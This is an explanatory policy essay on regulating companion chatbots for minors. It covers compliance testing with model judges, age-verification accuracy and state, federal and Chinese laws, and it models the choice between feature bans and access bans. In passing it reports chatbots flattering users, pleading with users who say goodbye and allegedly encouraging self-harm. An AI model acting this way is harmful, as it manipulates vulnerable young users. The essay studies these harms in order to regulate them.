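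- For claimed emotions, relationships and opinions, a simulated teenager could start with homework, become gradually more affectionate, ask whether the chatbot loves them, and then say goodbye. Judges would mark each reply against each clause.
- For memory, the tester could mention an allergy in one session and ask about a chocolate bar in the next. The regulator could also inspect the text that the company's software gives the model, to see whether the old information is there.
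- For flattery, the tester could run the same conversation twice and change only what the user did. If the ignored student decides to post insults about the classmates instead of speaking up, and the chatbot calls that thoughtful too, it is flattering the student.

The flattery test requires comparing conversations, so an investigator with only one transcript could not run it. Someone also has to judge which decisions deserve praise.

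Human raters are slow, so a large test would probably use a language model as the judge. Judges make mistakes, and when violations are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber them:

share flagged = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the true share of replies that break the rule, *s* is the share of violations that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. If 1% of 10,000 replies broke the rule, a judge that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable replies would catch 90 violations and miss 10. It would also flag 198 acceptable replies, so only 31% of its flags would be right.

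People would then need to review the flagged replies, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many the judge missed. If they measure *s* and *f* well, they can also recover the true rate:

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the example, that is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02), or 1%. The correction is sensitive to errors in *f*. If the judge's real false alarm rate were 2.5%, the same flags would mean that only about 0.4% of replies broke the rule. The two model judges in *CoMPASS* often disagreed, and human raters would also disagree about some replies, especially on flattery.

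If a tester runs *n* independent conversations and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. (The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.) The wellness app Flourish sent no manipulative replies in response to 200 goodbyes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%. After 3,000 conversations without a violation, the upper limit would be 0.1%. At that rate, a service that has a million conversations a day with minors could have up to 1,000 violations a day, and the maximum penalty for one day's violations would be $25 million if each counted separately.

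Testing cannot make a company certain that its chatbot complies with the strictest reading of "at any point". A regulation could solve this by setting a tolerated error rate for each clause, presumably much lower for encouraging suicide than for saying "I'm glad that helped". It could also set a deadline for fixing a failure after the company finds it.

### Disclosure laws and reasonable measures

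New York's older law, in force since 5 November 2025, is much less restrictive. It mainly requires a crisis protocol and regular notices that the user isn't talking to a human. It applies to companions, which it defines partly by three features: remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters (Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). A year later, the state restricted the first two features for minors.

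California's SB 243, which came into force in January 2026, was among the first companion laws and the first with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* explains that a company must generally tell users that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Users it knows are minors get reminders every three hours, whether or not they would be misled. New York's S9051B sets a much stricter standard for companies, since its ban on deception covers what might mislead "credulous and unthinking minors".

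SB 243 also lets injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, 2025). From July 2027, companies must report each year on their suicide protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports could give researchers data they lack now, though referral counts won't show how many users got help.

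In September 2026, California added SB 1119. Brinsa describes it as generally requiring "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviours, plus risk assessments and independent audits. A "reasonable measures" standard suits an unpredictable technology better than a flat ban, because a company that tests carefully and fixes its mistakes has a defence. But "reasonable" may come to mean whatever most companies already do.

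Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, before S9051B, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027. Most of them require reasonable measures to protect minors from harms such as sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Tobey and colleagues single out two that each go further in one respect. Washington requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly telling any user, including adults, that they are human. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. That may be stricter than New York's law for some products, because a language model is capable of producing almost anything and the ban applies to the whole product rather than to individual replies.

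### Model bills, Congress and China

Advocacy groups disagree about whether to target humanlike features at all. For minors, Public Citizen would ban simulated feelings, simulated relationships, and nudges to come back for companionship. Its list is shorter and clearer than New York's, and the ban on nudges would cover notifications that a character is waiting, which New York's law doesn't mention. The list omits flattery, though the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence against nudges.

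*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill, places few limits on the chatbot's personality. It protects users of all ages, requires a notice at the start, every hour and whenever someone asks if the chatbot is a real person, and makes companies liable for injuries. It also restricts the use of personal data from outside the conversations to shape replies. Applied to the Google DeepMind trial of memory, the bill would limit the questionnaire profile, while New York limits the memory of earlier sessions.

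U.S. Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* in March 2026, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would have the Federal Trade Commission ban rewards for frequent use, push notifications, unprompted messages and typing bubbles (the dots that suggest somebody is writing) for users known to be minors. An inspector could check for most of these features by looking at the screen, without interpreting a conversation. A separate House proposal, part of the KIDS Act package, had passed a committee by the spring and relies on disclosure, breaks after three hours and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

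In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft national rules for humanlike AI services, covering both adults and minors. The draft required companies to get a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It also barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or encourage dependence. These terms may have changed since the draft.

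The table shows how differently these rules would treat one message to a 14-year-old who has just said goodbye: "I missed you yesterday. Don't go yet."

| Rule | Status | Effect on the message |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Forbidden as a claimed feeling and an emotional appeal |
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Allowed, with regular notices |
| California, SB 243 | In force | Allowed, with reminders every three hours |
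| California, SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | The company must take reasonable measures against manipulation |
| Public Citizen's model bill | Proposal | Forbidden as a simulated feeling |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Proposal | Allowed, with hourly notices |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced March 2026 | Forbidden as an unprompted message; unclear as a reply |
| China's rules, as drafted | Draft of December 2025 | Probably forbidden, because the user has asked to leave |

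China's draft rules addressed goodbyes most directly. Emotional companion chatbots would have had to offer an easy way to exit, not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and stop promptly when asked. Such a rule would cover messages that hint at something interesting to keep the user talking, as well as pleas to stay. A tester could check compliance by saying goodbye and seeing whether the chatbot tries to prolong the conversation.

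## Age gating and bans on access

New York's list of forbidden features applies to minors and to anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, so a company that wants to keep those features for adults has to check users' ages. A law that bans minors from companion chatbots relies on the same checks, but mistakes are more serious because an adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to the whole product rather than just some features.

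### Four ways to check an age

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user enters a birth date. The company collects very little data, but the date may be false. According to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, Character.AI users could easily enter a fake age. Most users who lie claim to be older, because teenagers have a reason to claim to be 18 and adults have almost no reason to claim to be 15. A company can therefore usually believe a user who says they are a minor.

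Checking an identity document is more reliable. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and a checking service looks for signs of forgery and reads the birth date. The service may also ask for a selfie and compare it with the photo on the document, to stop a teenager from using a parent's passport. The chatbot company then receives the birth date, or just whether the user is old enough. The check can miss a good forgery, and it excludes adults who have no accepted document or don't want to send one. It also exposes the most data, because the image usually shows a name, a birth date and a face.

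Facial age estimation needs no document. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), part of the report on Australia's government-funded trial, describes four steps. A camera captures the face, and a trained model estimates age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The provider passes on an age or a yes-or-no result, then deletes the image. The model doesn't need to identify the person, but it will misjudge people who look old or young for their age. A teenager might hold an adult's photo up to the camera, so providers add checks for a live face.

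Most providers in the trial kept no biometric data. However, the trade publication Biometric Update reported a warning in the trial's preliminary findings that some companies were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Those tools would require companies to keep data they could otherwise delete.

Inference from behaviour uses information the company already has, such as how old the account is, when the person is active and what they talk about. A model uses these signals to estimate whether the user is probably a minor. It might misclassify a teacher who discusses homework every afternoon as a student, or a teenager on a parent's account as an adult because of the parent's history. Users don't have to submit anything new, but the company has to analyse everyone's activity, including that of adults who never wanted an age check.

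### Facial estimation near the age of 18

The best systems in the Australian trial had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, which makes 18 a poor cut-off. A system with an average error of 1.4 years that admitted everyone it estimated to be 18 or over would let in nearly four in ten people aged seventeen and a half, assuming its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age.

Companies therefore add a buffer. A system might ask anyone who looks under 25 for another form of proof, as British shops do when they sell alcohol. The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit without either a margin of error or a buffer. It reports that most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92% at the 18-plus threshold when the estimated age was 19 or over. If a true positive means an adult whom the system correctly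 passes, that rate doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds also pass.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how often facial age estimation wrongly passes minors. Its August 2025 update gives results for 33 algorithms. On photos from immigration offices, with a cut-off of 25, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 52%. A law that just requires "facial age estimation" could therefore lead to very different levels of protection, depending on the algorithm.

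A higher cut-off stops more minors but sends more adults to a second check. The table gives NIST's estimates for the algorithm that passed the fewest 17-year-olds.

| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors wrongly passed | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| 31 | 0.0% | 25.1% |

The figures for minors combine ages 13 to 17, using weights that NIST offers only as an illustration. They are lower than the 1.9% for 17-year-olds because younger teenagers are easier to recognise as minors.

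The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, which makes the method look more convenient than it would be on a chatbot with many young users. The same algorithm judged only 3% of 18-year-olds to be 25 or over, so the other 97% would need another check, as would about 90% of 20-year-olds. The people who gain privacy by using a selfie instead of a passport would mostly be well past 18.

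Accuracy also varies between groups. One algorithm had an average error of 2.3 years among people aged 18 to 24, the second lowest in the test on these photos. With a cut-off of 25, it wrongly passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the Australian trial's data and found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. These differences could leave some teenagers with less protection and wrongly restrict some adults.

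NIST's test leaves out much of what a determined teenager might try. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) excludes checks for a live person, defences against spoofing and fallback methods. NIST also didn't measure the effect of letting people try again, although its researchers found that age estimates for one man shifted when he talked, smiled, frowned or took off his glasses during a 60-second video.

Repeated attempts could considerably raise a teenager's chance of passing an age check. If a 17-year-old had a 1.9% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 17% chance of passing at least once. Attempts with the same face aren't independent, so most teenagers would probably have a smaller chance than that, and a few who look old would have a much larger one. Limiting attempts would help with both groups.

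Newer algorithms haven't made much difference. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest error rate in NIST's test with a cut-off of 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

### Who gets flagged among a million users

Even a fairly accurate age check can flag a lot of adults, because most chatbots have many more adult users than minors. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, including 80,000 minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 72,000 minors and 46,000 adults. These rates are hypothetical, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

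The system catches 72,000 minors and misses 8,000. It also flags 46,000 of the 920,000 adults. In total it flags 118,000 people, and 39% of them are adults. The general formula is:

adults' share of everyone flagged = *f* × (1 − *m*) ÷ [*d* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*)]

Here *m* is the share of users who are minors, *d* is the share of minors the system catches, and *f* is the share of adults it wrongly flags.

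The company can make the check stricter by requiring stronger evidence that someone is an adult. The table compares the example with a more lenient setting and a stricter one, again with assumed rates.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75% | 1% | 20,000 | 9,200 | 13% |
| Original example | 90% | 5% | 8,000 | 46,000 | 39% |
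| Strict | 97% | 15% | 2,400 | 138,000 | 64% |

Stricter settings flag more adults for each extra minor they catch. Moving from the lenient setting to the original one flags about three more adults for every extra minor caught. Moving from the original setting to the strict one flags about 16 more adults for every extra minor, because the remaining minors look or behave most like adults.

The share of users who are minors matters as much as the technology. Suppose 400,000 of the million users were minors, as might be true of a character app popular at school. At the original rates, only 8% of those flagged would be adults, but the system would miss 40,000 minors instead of 8,000.

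Appeals help adults, but they give minors a second chance to get through. Suppose that 90% of the wrongly flagged adults in the original example prove their age, and that 3% of the minors whom the system caught also pass the appeal, perhaps with an older sibling's help. Only 4,600 adults remain restricted, but the number of minors with adult access rises from 8,000 to 10,160. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F Successive Validation* finds that combining methods can reduce error rates, but the benefit depends on how easily a minor who fooled one check can fool the next.

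### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made the best-known attempt so far to keep teenagers away from companion chatbots. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would remove open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, minors could chat for two hours a day, and the company planned to reduce that limit before the cut-off. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in effect from 25 November.

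Character.AI removed open-ended chat, its central feature, for teenagers but still let them use the app for Stories, a safer interactive fiction format. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* notes that ordinary characters can also send unprompted messages, which Stories don't.

Character.AI built its own model to infer which users are minors. *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the model estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose to talk to. These choices are probably a useful clue, but many adults like the same fictional heroes as teenagers. A teenager who learns how the model works could also try to pass as an adult by starting a few conversations with characters that seem more adult.

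Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the move, but that there were questions about how the company would verify ages. Some teenagers on the app's Reddit forum had mixed feelings. One self-identified teenager was "so mad about the ban but also so happy", because it might finally end their addiction. Another was disappointed but thought the decision was right, because people their age got addicted.

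These comments suggest that not every teenager wants to get round a ban. Someone who has repeatedly tried to quit may welcome a limit they couldn't set for themselves. But the comments come from a few people reacting to news of the restriction, so they can't show whether teenagers slept better, saw more of their friends or moved to another chatbot. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected before the ban, stricter filters had led some teenagers to cut down and a few to try similar sites.

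Researchers could measure the restriction's effects by comparing users who were just under 18 on 25 November 2025 with users who had just turned 18, because the two groups are nearly the same age and only one lost open-ended chat. They would need to follow both groups for months and ask about other apps, since the company's records don't show whether a teenager stopped using companions or switched to another app. Users who lied about their age would make the comparison less accurate, though researchers could ask for their true ages separately.

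The company also gave users almost four weeks' notice. If earlier evidence on lost companions applies to teenagers, that warning probably made the change easier for the most attached users than an overnight shutdown would have.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI chose to keep minors on ChatGPT and give them a more restricted version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) describes a model that bases its prediction on the age of an account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up. It can also change later, so an adult who has used ChatGPT normally for months may suddenly get the teenage version.

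That version reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Parents who link their accounts can also set quiet hours, control whether ChatGPT uses memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI doesn't list flattery or claims to have feelings among the restrictions, so they cover only part of what New York will forbid from January.

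When the system isn't confident of a user's age, OpenAI applies the teenage version. An adult can switch to the adult version by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on a birth date or an age prediction, but not the images. Users who object to the behavioural analysis can avoid it by verifying their age, but this also involves a loss of privacy.

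OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder also puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so at that rate roughly 12 million minors would have adult access. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

The 12% figure also isn't enough to judge the system without the share of adults it wrongly flags as teenagers. A model that labelled everybody a teenager would miss no minors but be useless. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in teen mode and saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy, but such complaints can't establish a rate. If OpenAI published both rates, broken down by age, outsiders could do the same arithmetic as in the example above.

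The harm from a 12% error depends on what the age gate restricts. A 16-year-old who is mistaken for an adult and gets the standard ChatGPT is in much the same position as before age prediction existed. But OpenAI was also planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, and access to that would leave the 16-year-old worse off than before. The company's advisory board on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and OpenAI later postponed the launch indefinitely. Sherwood News reports that people inside the company worried about unhealthy emotional dependence as well as the age checks.

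A teenager could get around the system by using an adult's account. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, so a child who shares a parent's verified account keeps adult access. An older friend could also take the selfie. Opening a new account is less likely to work, because the company applies the teenage version when it has too little information. OpenAI says it is working to address attempts to bypass its safeguards, but its announcement doesn't report how common these attempts are or whether the teenage version has reduced harm.

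### The GUARD Act

Some lawmakers want to go further and make it illegal to offer AI companions to minors. The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its restriction. As introduced, the bill required every chatbot provider to verify users' ages before granting access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act*. This requirement would have covered adults using chatbots for tasks such as spreadsheet work.

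The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026, by 22 votes to none according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) lists three main parts:

- It bans AI companions for minors.
- It requires chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and are not licensed professionals.
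- It creates criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence.

Hawley told the committee that the bill was a response to chatbots that had groomed children and driven some to suicide. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office quotes him in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* as saying that Congress can't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Nobody has shown which humanlike features harm teenagers, so the senators' ban on companions has the practical advantage of not requiring Congress to choose which features to restrict.

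But some of the best-known allegations that the ban's supporters cite concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. The ban would cover those conversations only if the law counted ChatGPT as a companion. The criminal provisions on self-harm may be more relevant to those cases.

EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the bill's definition of "companion" was ambiguous enough to extend beyond general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could lead overcautious companies to block young people from other tools too. It also criticised the bill for offering no parental consent option and no appeal when a system misjudges someone's age. The committee later rewrote the bill, so some of these criticisms may not fit the current text. But civil liberties and privacy groups still called the language overly broad when the committee voted, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that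 would bar minors*.

The lack of an appeal would be a serious defect, because the 46,000 adults who lose access in the worked example would have no way to get it back. A parental consent rule is harder to judge. It would respect families who see a benefit, such as those of autistic teenagers who rehearse conversations with a companion, but give less protection to children whose parents don't pay much attention.

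Free speech groups oppose the age checks themselves. Nazzaro quotes their objection that the bill would demand government identification "or equivalent age verification" from any American who wants to use a chatbot. A law could ease this requirement by accepting facial age estimation, but NIST's results suggest that nearly all 18-year-olds would still need a document or some other proof. Limiting the checks to companion chatbots would help more, since people could still ask an ordinary chatbot about a medical problem without proving who they are.

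Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more broadly against both age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, considers them ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose warns that the resulting patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. A federal law that overrode state laws could reduce this problem, but it might also remove stricter protections such as New York's.

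The committee's amended version of the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) reached the full Senate on 11 May. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and they disagree about online child safety more generally. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117 in June, without the duty of care that some senators consider essential. A duty of care would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In August, a Senate committee approved another set of proposals, including some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

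### California's vetoed bill

California came close to a conditional ban in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. Such behaviour included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit conversation, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

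Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. Its supporters argued that a company should make a product safe before giving it to children, as a toy manufacturer has to. Technology trade groups replied that companies couldn't meet the standard and would cut teenagers off from useful tools. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, the state's disclosure law. He supported the vetoed bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on use by minors. He added that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely.

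Newsom's worry was reasonable, since testing cannot show that a chatbot is incapable of a bad reply. The word "foreseeably" narrows the standard somewhat, since a court might excuse a failure that nobody could have expected. But chatbot developers know that their products sometimes flatter people, so flattery is always foreseeable. A cautious company would probably have closed its companion chatbot to minors.

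The supporters' argument is stronger for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, where even a low failure rate may be unacceptable in a product aimed at children. A revised bill could have kept the strict standard for those two and required only reasonable precautions against flattery. California instead settled on the "reasonable measures" standard of SB 1119, while Connecticut's law came much closer to the bill Newsom rejected.

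## Feature bans and age gates compared

Because S9051B allows the listed features only after an age check, a feature ban for minors needs an age gate too. A law could avoid the gate by restricting those features for everybody, so legislators have three designs to choose from:

- No access for minors. Companies check ages and turn minors away, as the GUARD Act would require for AI companions.
- A restricted version for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. This is New York's design, and OpenAI's teenage version of ChatGPT works in a similar way.
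- A restricted version for everyone, which needs no age check.

No published study seems to compare feature bans and age gates directly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, and even less on which kind of law would prevent it. Any comparison has to rely on rough arithmetic, results from other industries, and what the courts are likely to allow.

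### New York's default age check

The signed text of S9051B, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets default rules for age checks that apply until regulations replace them. A company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer at least two methods, one of which must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

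Once a company has run a proper age check, the law protects only those minors whom the company actually knows to be minors. If a 16-year-old passes the check as an adult, the chatbot can lawfully say that it loves them. This is fair to companies, because every method of checking age makes mistakes, but the restricted version does nothing for teenagers who pass as adults.

### A simple model of exposure

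Let *q* be the share of minors who pass as adults. Let *f* be the share of minors on a restricted version who still regularly encounter forbidden features because the restrictions fail. Let *d* be the share of minors who, after losing access, move to an unregulated service. The table shows how many minors would remain exposed if *q* = 0.10, *f* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.30. Nobody has measured these values for chatbots, so the results only illustrate how the model works.

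| Design | Share of minors still exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No access for minors | *q* + (1 − *q*)*d* | 37% |
| Restricted version for minors and unchecked users | *q* + (1 − *q*)*f* | 23.5% |
| Restricted version for everyone | *f* | 15% |

The first two designs let the same teenagers through the age check, so which one protects more minors depends only on *d* and *f*. An access ban protects more than a feature ban if few minors switch to other services and the restricted version often fails, but fewer if the restrictions mostly work and other services are easy to find.

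In this model, restricting the features for everyone always does at least as well as restricting them for minors only. The difference is *q*(1 − *f*), or 8.5 percentage points with these values. It shrinks as age checks improve, so a universal ban has the largest advantage where checks are poor.

The word "regularly" is important in the definition of *f*. If a chatbot breaks a rule in one conversation out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, a teenager who has 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of encountering at least one violation. If a single "I'm glad that helped" counted as exposure, *f* would be very high for any heavy user and a feature ban would look useless, even though one such sentence is much less worrying than a romantic companion that says such things every night.

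### Lost benefits, adults and teenagers who leave

In the model, every teenager without access counts as a success. Under the assumed values, an access ban leaves 63% of minors without the kind of chatbot it covers. Some of them would be better off, but others would lose a place to rehearse a hard conversation or mention a worry they hadn't told anyone. A feature ban protects 76.5% of minors and lets them keep a plainer chatbot.

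It also leaves out adults. In the earlier example, a service with a million users had an age check that missed 8,000 minors. Extending the restrictions to everyone would protect another 6,800 minors but also restrict another 874,000 adults, or about 129 for each extra minor protected.

How much a feature ban would bother adults depends on the feature. Many would resent losing a companion's memory or a romantic character they had chosen, but few would campaign to keep flattery. The experiments on flattery's effects all enrolled adults, so the evidence for restricting it for everyone is better than the evidence for restricting it only for minors. Legislators could restrict some features for everyone and others only for minors.

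The model's most important omission is that teenagers may leave a restricted version as well. Some of those on Character.AI did so when filters made their conversations dull. If *m* is the share who leave the restricted version for an unregulated service, exposure under a feature ban for minors becomes:

*q* + (1 − *q*)[*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*]

If 10% leave the restricted version, exposure rises from 23.5% to about 31%. If about 18% leave, the feature ban does no better than the access ban. The restricted version therefore has to be good enough that most teenagers keep using it, which is an argument against banning harmless features as a precaution.

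### Australia's social media age limit

Australia has the best measurements of an access ban. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the rule took effect, and about 1,000 of them again three months later. The table gives the main changes reported in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and a figure on overall use that eSafety published separately.

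| Measure | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used Pinterest, which eSafety did not list as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children who agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

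The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using social media fell by only about a twentieth. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Another 18.2% said the platform had misjudged their age. Many had listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%), but few used a VPN or got help from their parents. So in the first three months, the limit failed more because platforms didn't check ages than because children got around the checks.

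Enforcement may have improved since then. Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s in the first year (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). The number of children kept off the platforms may be lower, because one child may have had several accounts or opened a new one after removal. Regulators say many teenagers still use social media.

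There were some signs of children moving to other services. They used messaging platforms and online games more often, and use of BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. But Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. This slightly eases the concern that restricting social media will push children towards chatbots, although a follow-up of this size could miss a small shift.

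Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% believed that the limit had not affected them. This is unsurprising because most account holders still had their accounts. The survey also had no comparison group, and it compared the end of one Australian school year with early in the next, so the season could explain some of the differences.

Social media differs from companion chatbots in ways that matter for *d*. Moving from Instagram to a smaller app is worthwhile for a teenager only if their friends move too, but they can switch companion apps alone, in an evening. Shared norms may also help less with companions. The share of children in Australia who thought that peers without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, but fewer teenagers are likely to use a companion just because everyone else does.

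The rise in the share of unaware parents may be the most relevant warning for chatbot regulation. Most young people who ask chatbots for emotional advice already keep it to themselves, and a teenager who is breaking a rule has another reason to. Parents might be less likely to find out if a conversation on an unregulated app went badly.

### Game curfews and loot boxes

China and South Korea have both limited when minors can play online games. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes on most days and banned them from playing at night. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of play from before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common.

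That study couldn't separate minors' accounts from adults', so it might have missed a real fall in heavy play among minors. It also can't show what happened after China cut the limit to three hours in a normal week in 2021. But it does show that a rule that was strict on paper didn't visibly change heavy play overall, even in a country where the state can tie game accounts to real names.

South Korea banned under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 until the end of 2021. Choi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* that the policy made practically no difference to internet use among the teenagers it targeted. Most mobile games were exempt, and teenagers could use a parent's identity to log in.

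Both gaming curfews limited time, while an access ban removes a product completely and a feature ban changes what it does. The curfews are closer to the two-hour daily limit that Character.AI used before it closed open-ended chat to minors. A teenager attached to one particular character may find that companion harder to replace than a game, so a time limit on one app could work better than it did for games.

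Belgium tried something closer to a universal feature ban. In 2018 its gambling regulator decided that paid loot boxes, which give players a random prize for real money, broke existing gambling law. Some large companies then removed them from their games in Belgium. But in *Breaking Ban*, Xiao (2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still made money from randomised purchases of some kind.

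This is a share of games and can't simply stand in for *f*, but it shows how badly a feature ban can fail without enforcement. If *f* were close to 0.82, an access ban would protect far more minors in the model than a feature ban. A feature ban could work better or worse for chatbots than for games. A regulator would have fewer products to watch, because a few companies provide most of the popular chatbots. But an inspector can see a loot box on the screen, while detecting sycophancy requires comparing conversations.

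### Privacy and enforcement

Adults who want the full product lose the same privacy to age checks under a feature ban for minors as under an access ban. Adults who refuse the check can't use the chatbot at all under an access ban, but under a feature ban they still get the restricted version, which may be all they need for a spreadsheet or a recipe.

California is trying a less intrusive check. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operating systems will have to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account on a device, and that apps will receive only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A chatbot company then doesn't need a selfie or a birth date. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet will be identified as an adult.

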